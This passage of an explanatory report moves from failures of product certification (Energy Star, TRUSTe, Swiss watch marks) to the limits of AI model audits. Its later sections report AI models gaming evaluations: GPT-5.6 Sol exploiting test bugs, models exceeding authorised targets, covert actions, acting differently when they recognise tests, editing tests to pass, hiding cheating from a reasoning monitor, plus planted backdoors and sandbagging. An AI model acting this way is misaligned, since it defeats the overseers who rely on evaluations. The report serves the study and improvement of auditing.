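The investigators then submitted 20 invented products with efficiency figures that met the programme's requirements. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a room air cleaner that the fake manufacturer's website pictured as a space heater with a feather duster attached. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. Officials later conceded that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because the online system sent an application to a person only if the numbers looked unusual.

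Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an independent body:

| Product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ventilating fan | Reviewers contacted the Home Ventilating Institute, learned that it had never tested the fan, and rejected it |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Reviewers rejected it because no accredited laboratory had certified it |
| Room air cleaner | Investigators left the UL file number blank, then claimed by email to meet the standard; reviewers approved it |
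| Decorative lights | Investigators sent results from an invented laboratory and got no answer |

The Energy Star programme approved 14 of the 16 products that needed no outside verification and rejected none. For products that did need it, the outside check worked both times a reviewer followed it up, and failed when the reviewer accepted an email instead. Two of the fake firms received purchase requests from real companies that had found them on the programme's website, including requests for large recurring orders of a power adapter.

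The test cannot show how many real products carried the label undeservedly. The investigators did not choose their products at random. One of them, Jonathan Meyer, told Graham in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that they moved on to odd products after ordinary ones were easily approved. GAO also left out the checks on products already on sale, such as retests of popular models and complaints from competitors. Those checks had some effect. After questions about how LG tested its refrigerators, for instance, the Department of Energy ordered the company to remove the label from some models, and the dispute went to court.

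Still, Energy Star did little to stop an applicant willing to lie, because it mostly put a government logo on manufacturers' own declarations. The agencies were already planning to require independent laboratory tests before approval in most product categories, and Graham reports that they tightened the programme after the investigation. Private schemes can have the same defect. Fromer mentions a "Made in USA" certification that businesses received without any oversight of where they made their goods.

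### Why untrustworthy sites sought a privacy seal

When a certifier checks little, its mark may attract the firms buyers want to avoid. Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, looked for this effect among TRUSTe's members. He took about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, and noted which ones TRUSTe listed as certified.

Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software entered a fresh email address into each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs it found and scan them for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau.

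| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe-certified | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not TRUSTe-certified | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine-certified | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Not BBBOnLine-certified | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. By Bayes' rule, a seal helps visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. On Edelman's figures, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

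Edelman attributes the gap to adverse selection among applicants. A dubious site has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and only a demanding check would keep it out. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports. Some of its rules also repeated duties sites already had, such as the legal requirement to let people unsubscribe from marketing email. According to a TRUSTe fact sheet that Edelman cites, the company had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

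In theory, visitors should learn to ignore such a seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because some users learn slowly. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that hoped to avoid federal regulation, and their reputation could have helped the dubious sites that joined later. The share of members counted as untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This trend is rougher evidence than the main comparison because Edelman had no record of how sites had behaved in earlier years and assumed that their trustworthiness had not changed.

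TRUSTe disputed an earlier version of the study in 2006, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also pointed out that one of the four companies Edelman had singled out on his blog had never held a seal, although it admitted that its customer list had included that company by mistake. Edelman kept his conclusion in the journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

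The 12% figure does little to answer Edelman because it doesn't show how many of the untrustworthy applicants failed. TRUSTe's better objection was that SiteAdvisor is no authority on privacy. SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's seal concerned whether a site disclosed its uses of personal data and followed its own policy. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, counters that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

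TRUSTe's members also tended to run complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimated effect shrank but remained statistically significant. His study is good evidence that the seal misled people about the things they cared about, but weaker evidence that TRUSTe failed to apply its own rules.

The BBBOnLine figures are only weak evidence for stricter checks. That scheme examined applicants in more detail and required them to join a local bureau first, but its apparent advantage depends on three bad sites and was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or forms, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants. It reported only 631 certificates in total and later closed the privacy seal to new members.

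### The duty to control a certification mark

Under the U.S. Code, an organisation can register a certification mark only if it exercises "legitimate control" over the mark's use. The Code also lets a challenger ask for the registration to be cancelled at any time on any of four special grounds: the owner does not control the mark, makes or sells the certified goods itself, permits the mark's use for purposes other than certifying, or discriminates against firms that meet its standards.

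Owners control the use of their marks mainly through written licences, which let them withdraw the mark from a firm that no longer qualifies. But the law doesn't specify how much control is enough. The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the US Patent and Trademark Office, addressed this question in a 2012 case about Swiss watches. *Running Like Clockwork* (Heavner, 2013) explains the case in detail.

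The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry owned the certification marks SWISS and SWISS MADE. A watch qualified if its movement was made in Switzerland and its casing and final inspection took place there. Swiss Watch International, an American manufacturer, could not register its own names because of the Federation's marks, so it asked the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board to cancel them. The TTABlog (2012) lists the company's five grounds: use for purposes other than certification, lack of control, discrimination, genericness (that "Swiss" had become the ordinary word for a type of watch) and fraud on the trademark office. The Board rejected all five.

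The Board held that complete control over a mark's use may be impossible and that an owner need only take "reasonable steps" to prevent the public from being misled. The Federation had opposed conflicting trademark applications, monitored the internet and trade press, obtained sample watches, and acted against mislabelled ones. The challenger had found some misuse, but not enough to justify cancelling the marks.

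The discrimination claim failed for a different reason. Swiss Watch International argued that the standard was wrong because a watch could be Swiss without being cased in Switzerland. The Board said it could judge only whether the Federation applied its standard uniformly, not whether the standard was good. There was also no evidence that the company had ever formally applied for certification.

An earlier challenge to UL had ended similarly. Midwest Plastic Fabricators complained that plastic pipe fittings carrying the UL mark had failed impact tests, according to the extract of the case on vLex. Heavner writes that a federal appeals court held in 1990 that a few counterfeit or substandard products did not prove that UL lacked reasonable control, particularly since it had acted against most of them.

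An owner therefore breaches the duty if it makes little effort, but not if it makes an effort and misses some cases. Heavner notes that challengers, including failed applicants and disgruntled consumers, have mostly lost. Even a consumer who won would gain little, because cancellation ends the owner's registration but does not by itself remove bad products from sale.

### ISO rules and the FTC's guides

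Holders of management-system certificates face stricter rules on display. The discussion begun by Bob the QE quotes an older edition of ISO 17021, the standard for bodies that issue these certificates. That edition forbids firms to put the mark on a product, on packaging that consumers see, or anywhere else that people might take it as a statement about the product. Firms also may not imply that the certificate covers activities outside its scope, and they must stop using advertising that mentions the certificate if the certifier suspends it.

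These rules directly address scope inflation and expired marks. The certifier has to enforce them, even though the firm breaking them is its paying client. The auditor who told the story about the service centres was enforcing them, but only after the literature had gone out.

The FTC works from the other end and asks what a buyer would understand. Its guides on environmental marketing, in eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, treat it as deceptive to claim or imply certification by an independent body when there was none. Several of the examples are instructive:

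- A lighting manufacturer displays the seal of an "EcoFriendly Building Association" because it is a member. This is deceptive, since buyers will assume that the association evaluated the lights.
- A certifier awards an "EarthSmart" seal for low chemical emissions. The seal misleads if it appears alone, because buyers will think that the product has broad environmental benefits. The seller can fix this by printing the actual criterion beside it.
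- A "Certified Non-Toxic" seal comes from a body on which industry members can veto changes to the standard. Buyers will take that body to be independent, so the seal is deceptive.
- A paper company pays an outside association a reasonable fee for certification. The FTC accepts this, because buyers expect firms to pay.

Under the guides, a seller with a genuine certificate still needs evidence for every claim that the seal reasonably conveys to buyers. The guides concern environmental claims, but the FTC brought the TRUSTe case under its general power against deceptive practices, which is not limited to any one industry. Violating a final FTC order carries a penalty, which was up to $16,000 per violation at the time of the TRUSTe settlement.

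### Public registers

Buyers are more likely to detect a counterfeit mark if they search the certifier's own list of current certificates than if they look only at the label. TRUSTe required members to display a clickable seal that linked to a page on TRUSTe's website showing the company's name, the seals it held and their validity dates. The page also helped visitors spot expired seals and, if they understood the names of the different programmes, scope inflation.

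However, a register cannot correct the certifier's own mistakes. TRUSTe listed a company as a customer that it had never certified. Most of GAO's invented products appeared on the Energy Star website, so a shopper who looked up the fake refrigerator would have found it there. A register worked well in the case of the rejected fan because the reviewer asked a separate body, which had no record of the fan, so the investigators could not pass the check by lying on the form.

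### How much freedom certifiers should have

Fromer thinks that American law leaves certifiers too much discretion. They can write standards so vague that nobody can tell whether a refusal was fair, or rewrite a clear standard to shut out a particular business. In one of her examples, a certifier withheld a kosher certificate from a fashionable New York restaurant until it changed its name. In another, an independent film about a serial killer could not get an R rating, although its producer said that much gorier non-independent films had received one.

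She proposes that certifiers publish their criteria and the reasons for their decisions, let affected businesses comment before a standard changes, and undergo random audits of their decisions. Competition authorities would deal with any remaining abuses. She does not ask the government to write the standards. The Swiss watch decision supports her diagnosis, since the Board would not consider whether the Federation's criteria made sense.

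There are good reasons to leave certifiers some freedom. Fromer herself accepts that redefining a standard can help competition, and fixed standards go out of date. GAO reports that *Consumer Reports* complained in 2008 that the federal tests behind the Energy Star label had fallen behind technology. Mechanical rules are also easy to satisfy dishonestly. Energy Star's online system approved the petrol-powered alarm clock because its figures were plausible, and a person who read the form and had the discretion to reject it would have stopped it. More procedure also takes time and money, as BBBOnLine's backlog suggests.

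These arguments justify letting certifiers use judgement when they set standards and decide cases, but not secrecy, because a certifier can publish its criteria and reasons and still change the criteria every year. Random audits seem the most useful of Fromer's proposals. GAO's undercover applications were in effect such an audit, and they revealed weaknesses that a shopper could not have seen.

### What misuse could look like for AI developers

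None of the cases above involves an AI developer. The public record on frontier AI does contain disagreement over how developers describe outside work. *Mother Jones*, for example, disputed that the investigation after the Hugging Face attack should be called an "independent assessment", but that dispute was not about misuse of a certification mark. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Form of misuse | Possible version in AI | Who could act |
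|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit mark | A start-up copies another firm's AIUC-1 certificate onto its sales page | The scheme owner; buyers who check with it |
| Mark kept too long | A vendor still advertises its AI agent as certified after the one-year certificate has ended | The certifier |
| Scope inflation | A developer cites a SOC 2 report on its customer service as proof that its model weights are secure | The accounting firm; customers who read the full report |
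| Self-awarded seal | A developer designs a "Verified Safe AI" shield for its own models | The FTC |
| Mark without real checks | A certification body issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates after reading only template documents | The accreditation body |

Scope inflation is the most likely problem, because developers already hold genuine certificates whose names suggest a broader scope than they have. A developer that announces an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as Anthropic did in 2025, is making an ordinary factual statement. If it put the certifier's logo beside a claim that a model is safe, on the page where customers choose a model, it would be using the certificate to support a claim that no auditor had examined. ISO's ban on using such marks on products fits this situation, but a model has no physical packaging, so certifiers would need to decide whether the page describing a model, or its system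 card, counts as packaging.

Readers may mistake an evaluator's name in a system card for approval. Testing a model does not give its developer a certification mark, so a mark owner's duty to control its mark does not apply. The FTC's guides treat a seller's use of an outside organisation's name as a possible endorsement. The guides could cover an advertisement that names the evaluator, but it is less clear that they would cover a technical document that accurately reports a test.

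The contract between the evaluator and the developer probably matters more. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without the company's approval, so it can publicly correct a misleading summary of its work. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so it could not do this as easily. Developers could also use the FTC's remedy for the "EarthSmart" seal by printing the criterion beside the name. Readers who see only "An outside laboratory tested this model" may assume that the laboratory approved it. They are much less likely to assume this if the developer writes that the laboratory spent two weeks in May testing whether the model would help with cyberattacks, found that it gave some help, and did not examine anything else.

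## Why checking only the final output gives weak assurance

Suppose the laboratory that spent two weeks testing whether a model would help with cyberattacks had found no problems. This would be output testing, which judges a product only by examining finished units or, for an AI model, its responses. A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a failure may be too rare to appear in the sample, the test may measure something that only roughly corresponds to safety, or the model may behave better in the laboratory than it does for customers.

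### Rare failures and the rule of three

If a product passes all of n independent trials, its true failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule comes from asking how bad a product could be and still pass. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect run satisfies:

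(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An evaluator who runs 10,000 prompts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 300 per million. If customers send the model a million prompts a day, that could mean 300 failures daily. This figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the test can't show that.

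In September 2026, OpenAI published a result of this kind from a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which checked whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The improvement is unlikely to be luck even if the test was small, since a model that still failed 48% of the time would pass ten trials in a row only about once in 700 attempts. But the number of trials determines whether Astra's failure rate could still be as high as 3% or only as high as 0.03%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

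The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Tests of AI models often break both conditions. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 scenarios and rewords each one 500 times. This produces 10,000 prompts, but if the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the evaluator has run only about 20 trials. A clean result would then be compatible with failure in up to 14% of scenarios. And if all the prompts are short questions in English, the result may not apply to a customer who leaves an agent working for hours in Portuguese.

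Attackers are a further problem because they choose their inputs deliberately. A model that fails on only one prompt in a billion is still unsafe if someone can find that prompt and reuse it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the number of possible inputs is so vast evaluators must guess which ones matter. Tests based on these guesses have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). Running more test prompts will not reveal a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger.

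### Tests that measure a stand-in

Food laboratories often estimate protein by measuring nitrogen and multiplying by 6.25, because protein is about 16% nitrogen by weight. In China, suppliers who had watered down milk exploited this by adding melamine, a cheap industrial chemical that is about two-thirds nitrogen. Each gram of melamine registered as roughly four grams of protein, so the diluted milk passed the test.

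Melamine can damage the kidneys. By January 2009, officials had counted about 300,000 children affected by the contaminated milk, including 54,000 who had needed hospital treatment, and had attributed six babies' deaths to it. Sanlu Group, the producer at the centre of the scandal, had begun receiving complaints about kidney stones in December 2007.

Even with correct nitrogen measurements, the reading was a good guide to protein only if nobody added nitrogen from another source. Paying suppliers according to the reading gave them a reason to add it.

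A better output test did expose the problem. In September 2008, inspectors published the results of tests for melamine itself, which they found in infant formula from 22 companies. All 11 of Sanlu's samples failed. But only one of the 35 samples from Yili, another large producer, failed, so an inspector who tested ten of those 35 at random would have had about a 71% chance of missing it. Output tests can work well when testers know exactly which fault to look for and take enough samples.

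Benchmark scores for AI models are also only proxies for what they are meant to measure. A developer can raise a score by training the model on questions close to those in the test. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Scores can be inflated without anyone at the company intending it, because a model can learn by itself to exploit a badly protected test.

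METR had this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day. Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

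The results depended enormously on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model can do, which matters more to someone worried about dangerous abilities. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

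METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Because its own test had become unreliable, METR based this conclusion mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Readers of a certificate that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would not learn any of this.

### Behaving differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested, using signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed.

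The laboratories accurately measured emissions from the same cars that customers could buy, so Volkswagen's scheme differed from the simpler trick of submitting a specially prepared version. Researchers at West Virginia University began to expose the scheme when they put portable equipment in cars and measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. The American environmental regulator publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015.

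Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may recognize a test without anyone having designed it to, for example because a scenario is contrived or a question is unusually neat. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In a harmless early case, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a 2024 retrieval test that someone might have planted an odd sentence to see whether it was paying attention.

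*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests, using 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, including chats and long coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked badly for another.

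Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

These scores probably overstate how often models notice tests spontaneously, because the researchers asked them directly. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic. Style affected the judgments too, since every model that judged the transcripts found those written by Claude models more like real use. Still, recognition well above chance casts doubt on a test if the model acts on that recognition.

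### Whether models act on what they recognise

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. The model took fewer covert actions with these remarks in its reasoning than without them.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some honeypot scenarios, which are staged opportunities to misbehave.

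Later findings are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights. Anthropic reported that awareness and reasoning about grading had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8, but considered both trends worth watching. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

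The effect therefore occurs in at least some models and tests, but its size varies too much for an evaluator to measure it in one model and subtract the same amount from another model's score.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of 10,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 trials show how it behaves with customers, so the ceiling that a clean result puts on its failure rate rises from roughly 300 failures per million uses to 3,000. The evaluator does not know which 1,000 they are. If the model recognises every trial, a clean result sets no ceiling.

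Evaluators sometimes look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's responses for remarks about being tested. Frequent remarks of this kind are a useful warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks so often.

Low rates of expressed test awareness are harder to interpret. Heidari and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity, and found that it could distinguish test prompts from real conversations better than chance in all six open-weight models they examined. Yet a separate model that judged the written responses found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them, and the two measures hardly matched on individual prompts. This may mean that models detect a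 test without mentioning it, or that the probe picks up some other difference between the prompts. However, pushing the models' internal activity in the direction the probe had identified made them mention testing more often, so the probe seems to capture something relevant to test awareness.

Developers report similar difficulties. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned testing in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak test, but the report cautions that not mentioning a test is not evidence that a model is unaware of it. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

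METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models appear much better behaved, METR could become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether they have, because settling it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

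### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues had argued for deeper access in 2024. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading proprietary models relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees the outputs. The paper compares it with three alternatives:

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests and hand-written attacks |
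| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | More efficient searches for failures |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Stronger attacks and a search for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results | Tests aimed at likely weak points |

The basic argument is that a limited number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists. White-box access helps because an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. This finds failures that a person would be unlikely to think of, including some triggered by text that looks like gibberish. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 began as white-box attacks on open models that researchers then found also worked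 on the closed ones.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them, and a small amount of further training can almost entirely undo the refusals. An auditor who only sends prompts may mistake a refusal for inability. This mistake becomes serious if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers retrain the model.

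Deeper access also lets auditors study a system's parts separately. When a chatbot blocks a request, a black-box tester often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter intervened. If the model would have complied without the filter, it could be dangerous in a product that lacks one.

Another of the paper's examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor could talk to the model as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers. A white-box auditor could test whether a classifier can detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier could, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

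Developers have good reason to be cautious, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help criminals. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in secure rooms on site. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality contracts, and nuclear inspectors routinely visit sensitive facilities.

This description of audit practice is now partly out of date. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a version without its usual guardrails. The embedded evaluations agreed later in 2026 go further, but only a few organisations have such contracts.

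Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, has strengthened the case against checking only final outputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. An auditor with only black-box access cannot make that adjustment. Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, expect final outputs to become less informative for other reasons too. Future systems may combine several interacting models, give deceptive answers or deliberately underperform. Companies may also keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, so people testing the public product would not encounter them.

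White-box methods also have weaknesses. Casper and colleagues concede that tools for interpreting models are imperfect, and the poor match between probe and text in the study by Heidari and colleagues is an example. An auditor who sees the weights could still misunderstand them. The 2024 paper makes a convincing case that black-box tests cannot support a broad claim that a model is safe, but an auditor with deeper access may not be able to support one either.

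### What output tests can establish

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should get at least black-box access. Its strongest point is that a model's responses are evidence about the actual system. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor who has read only the developer's documents may not know how the finished model behaves. A tester who writes the questions and records the answers also has less need to trust the developer's account.

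Output tests are also practical. They are relatively cheap and reveal few trade secrets, so auditors can repeat them often and use the same test on different companies' models. Even if a developer completely redesigns a model, the auditor can reuse the test as long as the model has the same kinds of input and output.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about how much further access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that must work for many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes are high enough to warrant close scrutiny.

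Black-box results may not reflect how an AI model would behave in practice, because some models can recognise a test and may change their behaviour in response. Cen and Alur claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect an AI system's behaviour, in contrast to audits of human recruiters, who could hide their prejudices. That is reasonable for simple software that scores job applications, but it no longer holds for models that can recognise a test.

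Output tests are most conclusive when they find a problem. A single confirmed failure disproves a claim that a model never behaves in a certain way, regardless of the developer's records. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating is capable of that task. Running the same test on two versions can show whether a problem has become more or less common, provided the newer version isn't just better at recognising the test.

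Evaluators can also make clean results more meaningful by using more realistic tests and reporting how recognisable those tests were. Li and colleagues recommend reporting evaluation awareness alongside safety scores for this reason. When evaluators rebuilt Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, to look more like real use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the new transcripts less test-like than the originals 74% of the time. Checks on real traffic would be the closest equivalent to measuring a Volkswagen's exhaust on the road.

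A certification scheme must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which a starting assumption stands until the evidence overturns it, like a presumption in law. If a scheme requires fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses and presumes that models are safe, a developer could pass after ten trials without a failure, because those trials don't overturn the presumption. If the scheme presumes that models are unsafe, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, all resembling real use, or about three million if the limit were one failure per million.

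## What auditing the production process adds, and how it fails

Few evaluators could run three million realistic trials on a model before its release, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time they finished. Auditors in older industries face a similar limit, so they also study how a company makes and controls its product. A process audit relies on records, interviews and observation, and it can reveal why a product is likely to fail before anyone sees it fail. Its main weakness is that the audited company writes most of the records.

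### What an auditor looks for in a factory

At the power strip factory, an auditor would read the purchase orders for wire, the machine settings, the factory's own test results and the customer complaints. The auditor would also watch the production line and ask workers what they do when a strip fails a test.

A useful check, which auditors call a mass balance, compares what went into the factory with what came out. If each strip needs 60 grams of copper and the factory sold 100,000 strips last month, it should have used 6 tonnes. If the invoices and stock records account for only 4 tonnes, some of the strips may have thinner wire than the laboratory approved. The mass balance covers all 100,000 strips, so it can reveal a problem that a laboratory would miss by testing ten strips from a good batch. It works best if the auditor gets the figures from the copper supplier, because the factory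 cannot easily alter those.

### The records of a model pipeline

A model pipeline is the data, training runs, saved versions, safeguards, settings and release decisions that produce a deployed AI system. Suppose a developer asks for an audit of a coding agent that has passed 10,000 output tests without a failure. The developer's records could still reveal serious faults.

**Training data and logs.** Someone may have planted a backdoor by adding several hundred files to the training data that pair an odd phrase with insecure code. None of the 10,000 tests contains the phrase, but an auditor who searches the data for strange repeated text could find it. The training logs might also show that the agent earned full marks on thousands of exercises by editing the tests instead of fixing the program.

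Suppose a developer has a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning, and it caught the agent cheating on 12% of exercises at one checkpoint and on none at the next. Between the two checkpoints, the developer started penalising the agent whenever the monitor caught it. The agent may have stopped cheating, or it may only have stopped writing about it. An auditor with both checkpoints can find out which by running them on exercises where cheating leaves other traces.

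The change log shows that in March the developer loosened the filter against cyberattack requests for one large customer, whose legitimate security work the filter kept blocking. The evaluators tested the standard version, so their results don't apply to the version that customer uses.

According to the minutes of the release meeting, the agent failed the company's own test for dangerous cyber skills four times. It passed on the fifth attempt, after staff reworded the instructions, and managers reported only that result.

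**Incident records.** Customers have reported 40 cases in a million sessions of the agent deleting files it should have left alone. At that rate, 10,000 tests had about a 67% chance of showing no such failure.

**Compute records.** An auditor can apply the copper calculation to computing power. The company has 20,000 chips, which could supply 43.2 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Its disclosed training runs, research and customer traffic add up to 31 million. The remaining 12.2 million would be enough to run about 5,600 chips for the whole quarter. Idle and broken chips may explain some of the gap, but so could a large undisclosed training run.

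An auditor can learn from staff interviews where practice departs from written policy. For example, the policy may require a person to review every alarm from the monitor within an hour, but an engineer may tell the auditor that nobody looks at the alarms at weekends.

Several of these faults lie outside the product the evaluators tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that an audit should cover the whole company. A developer runs many models at once, including internal research models and versions for particular customers, and an auditor may examine only the safest one. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

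A developer can also refuse to hand over a record. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should draw an adverse inference if the developer has no adequate reason for refusing, as financial auditing standards already provide. This stops a developer from gaining by withholding its worst evidence, but only if the auditor knows that the record exists.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels grade an audit by how much the auditor sees and how much they must trust the company. Auditors at each level also get all the access given at lower levels. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

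| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; chains of thought; some internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; compute, incident and decision records; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive attacks; checks for deliberate underperformance; comparing policy with practice | $1 million or more |
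| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; full compute accounts; authority to examine anything | Automated monitoring of models and computing; review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; several independently chosen audit teams | Inspection of chips for tampering; short-notice visits and interviews; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |

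At AAL-1, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so the audit can't rule out deliberate concealment, or even an honest difference between the documents and what staff do. Some other professions would not call this an audit. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. For the invented coding agent, an AAL-1 auditor might well report the 10,000 clean tests and little else.

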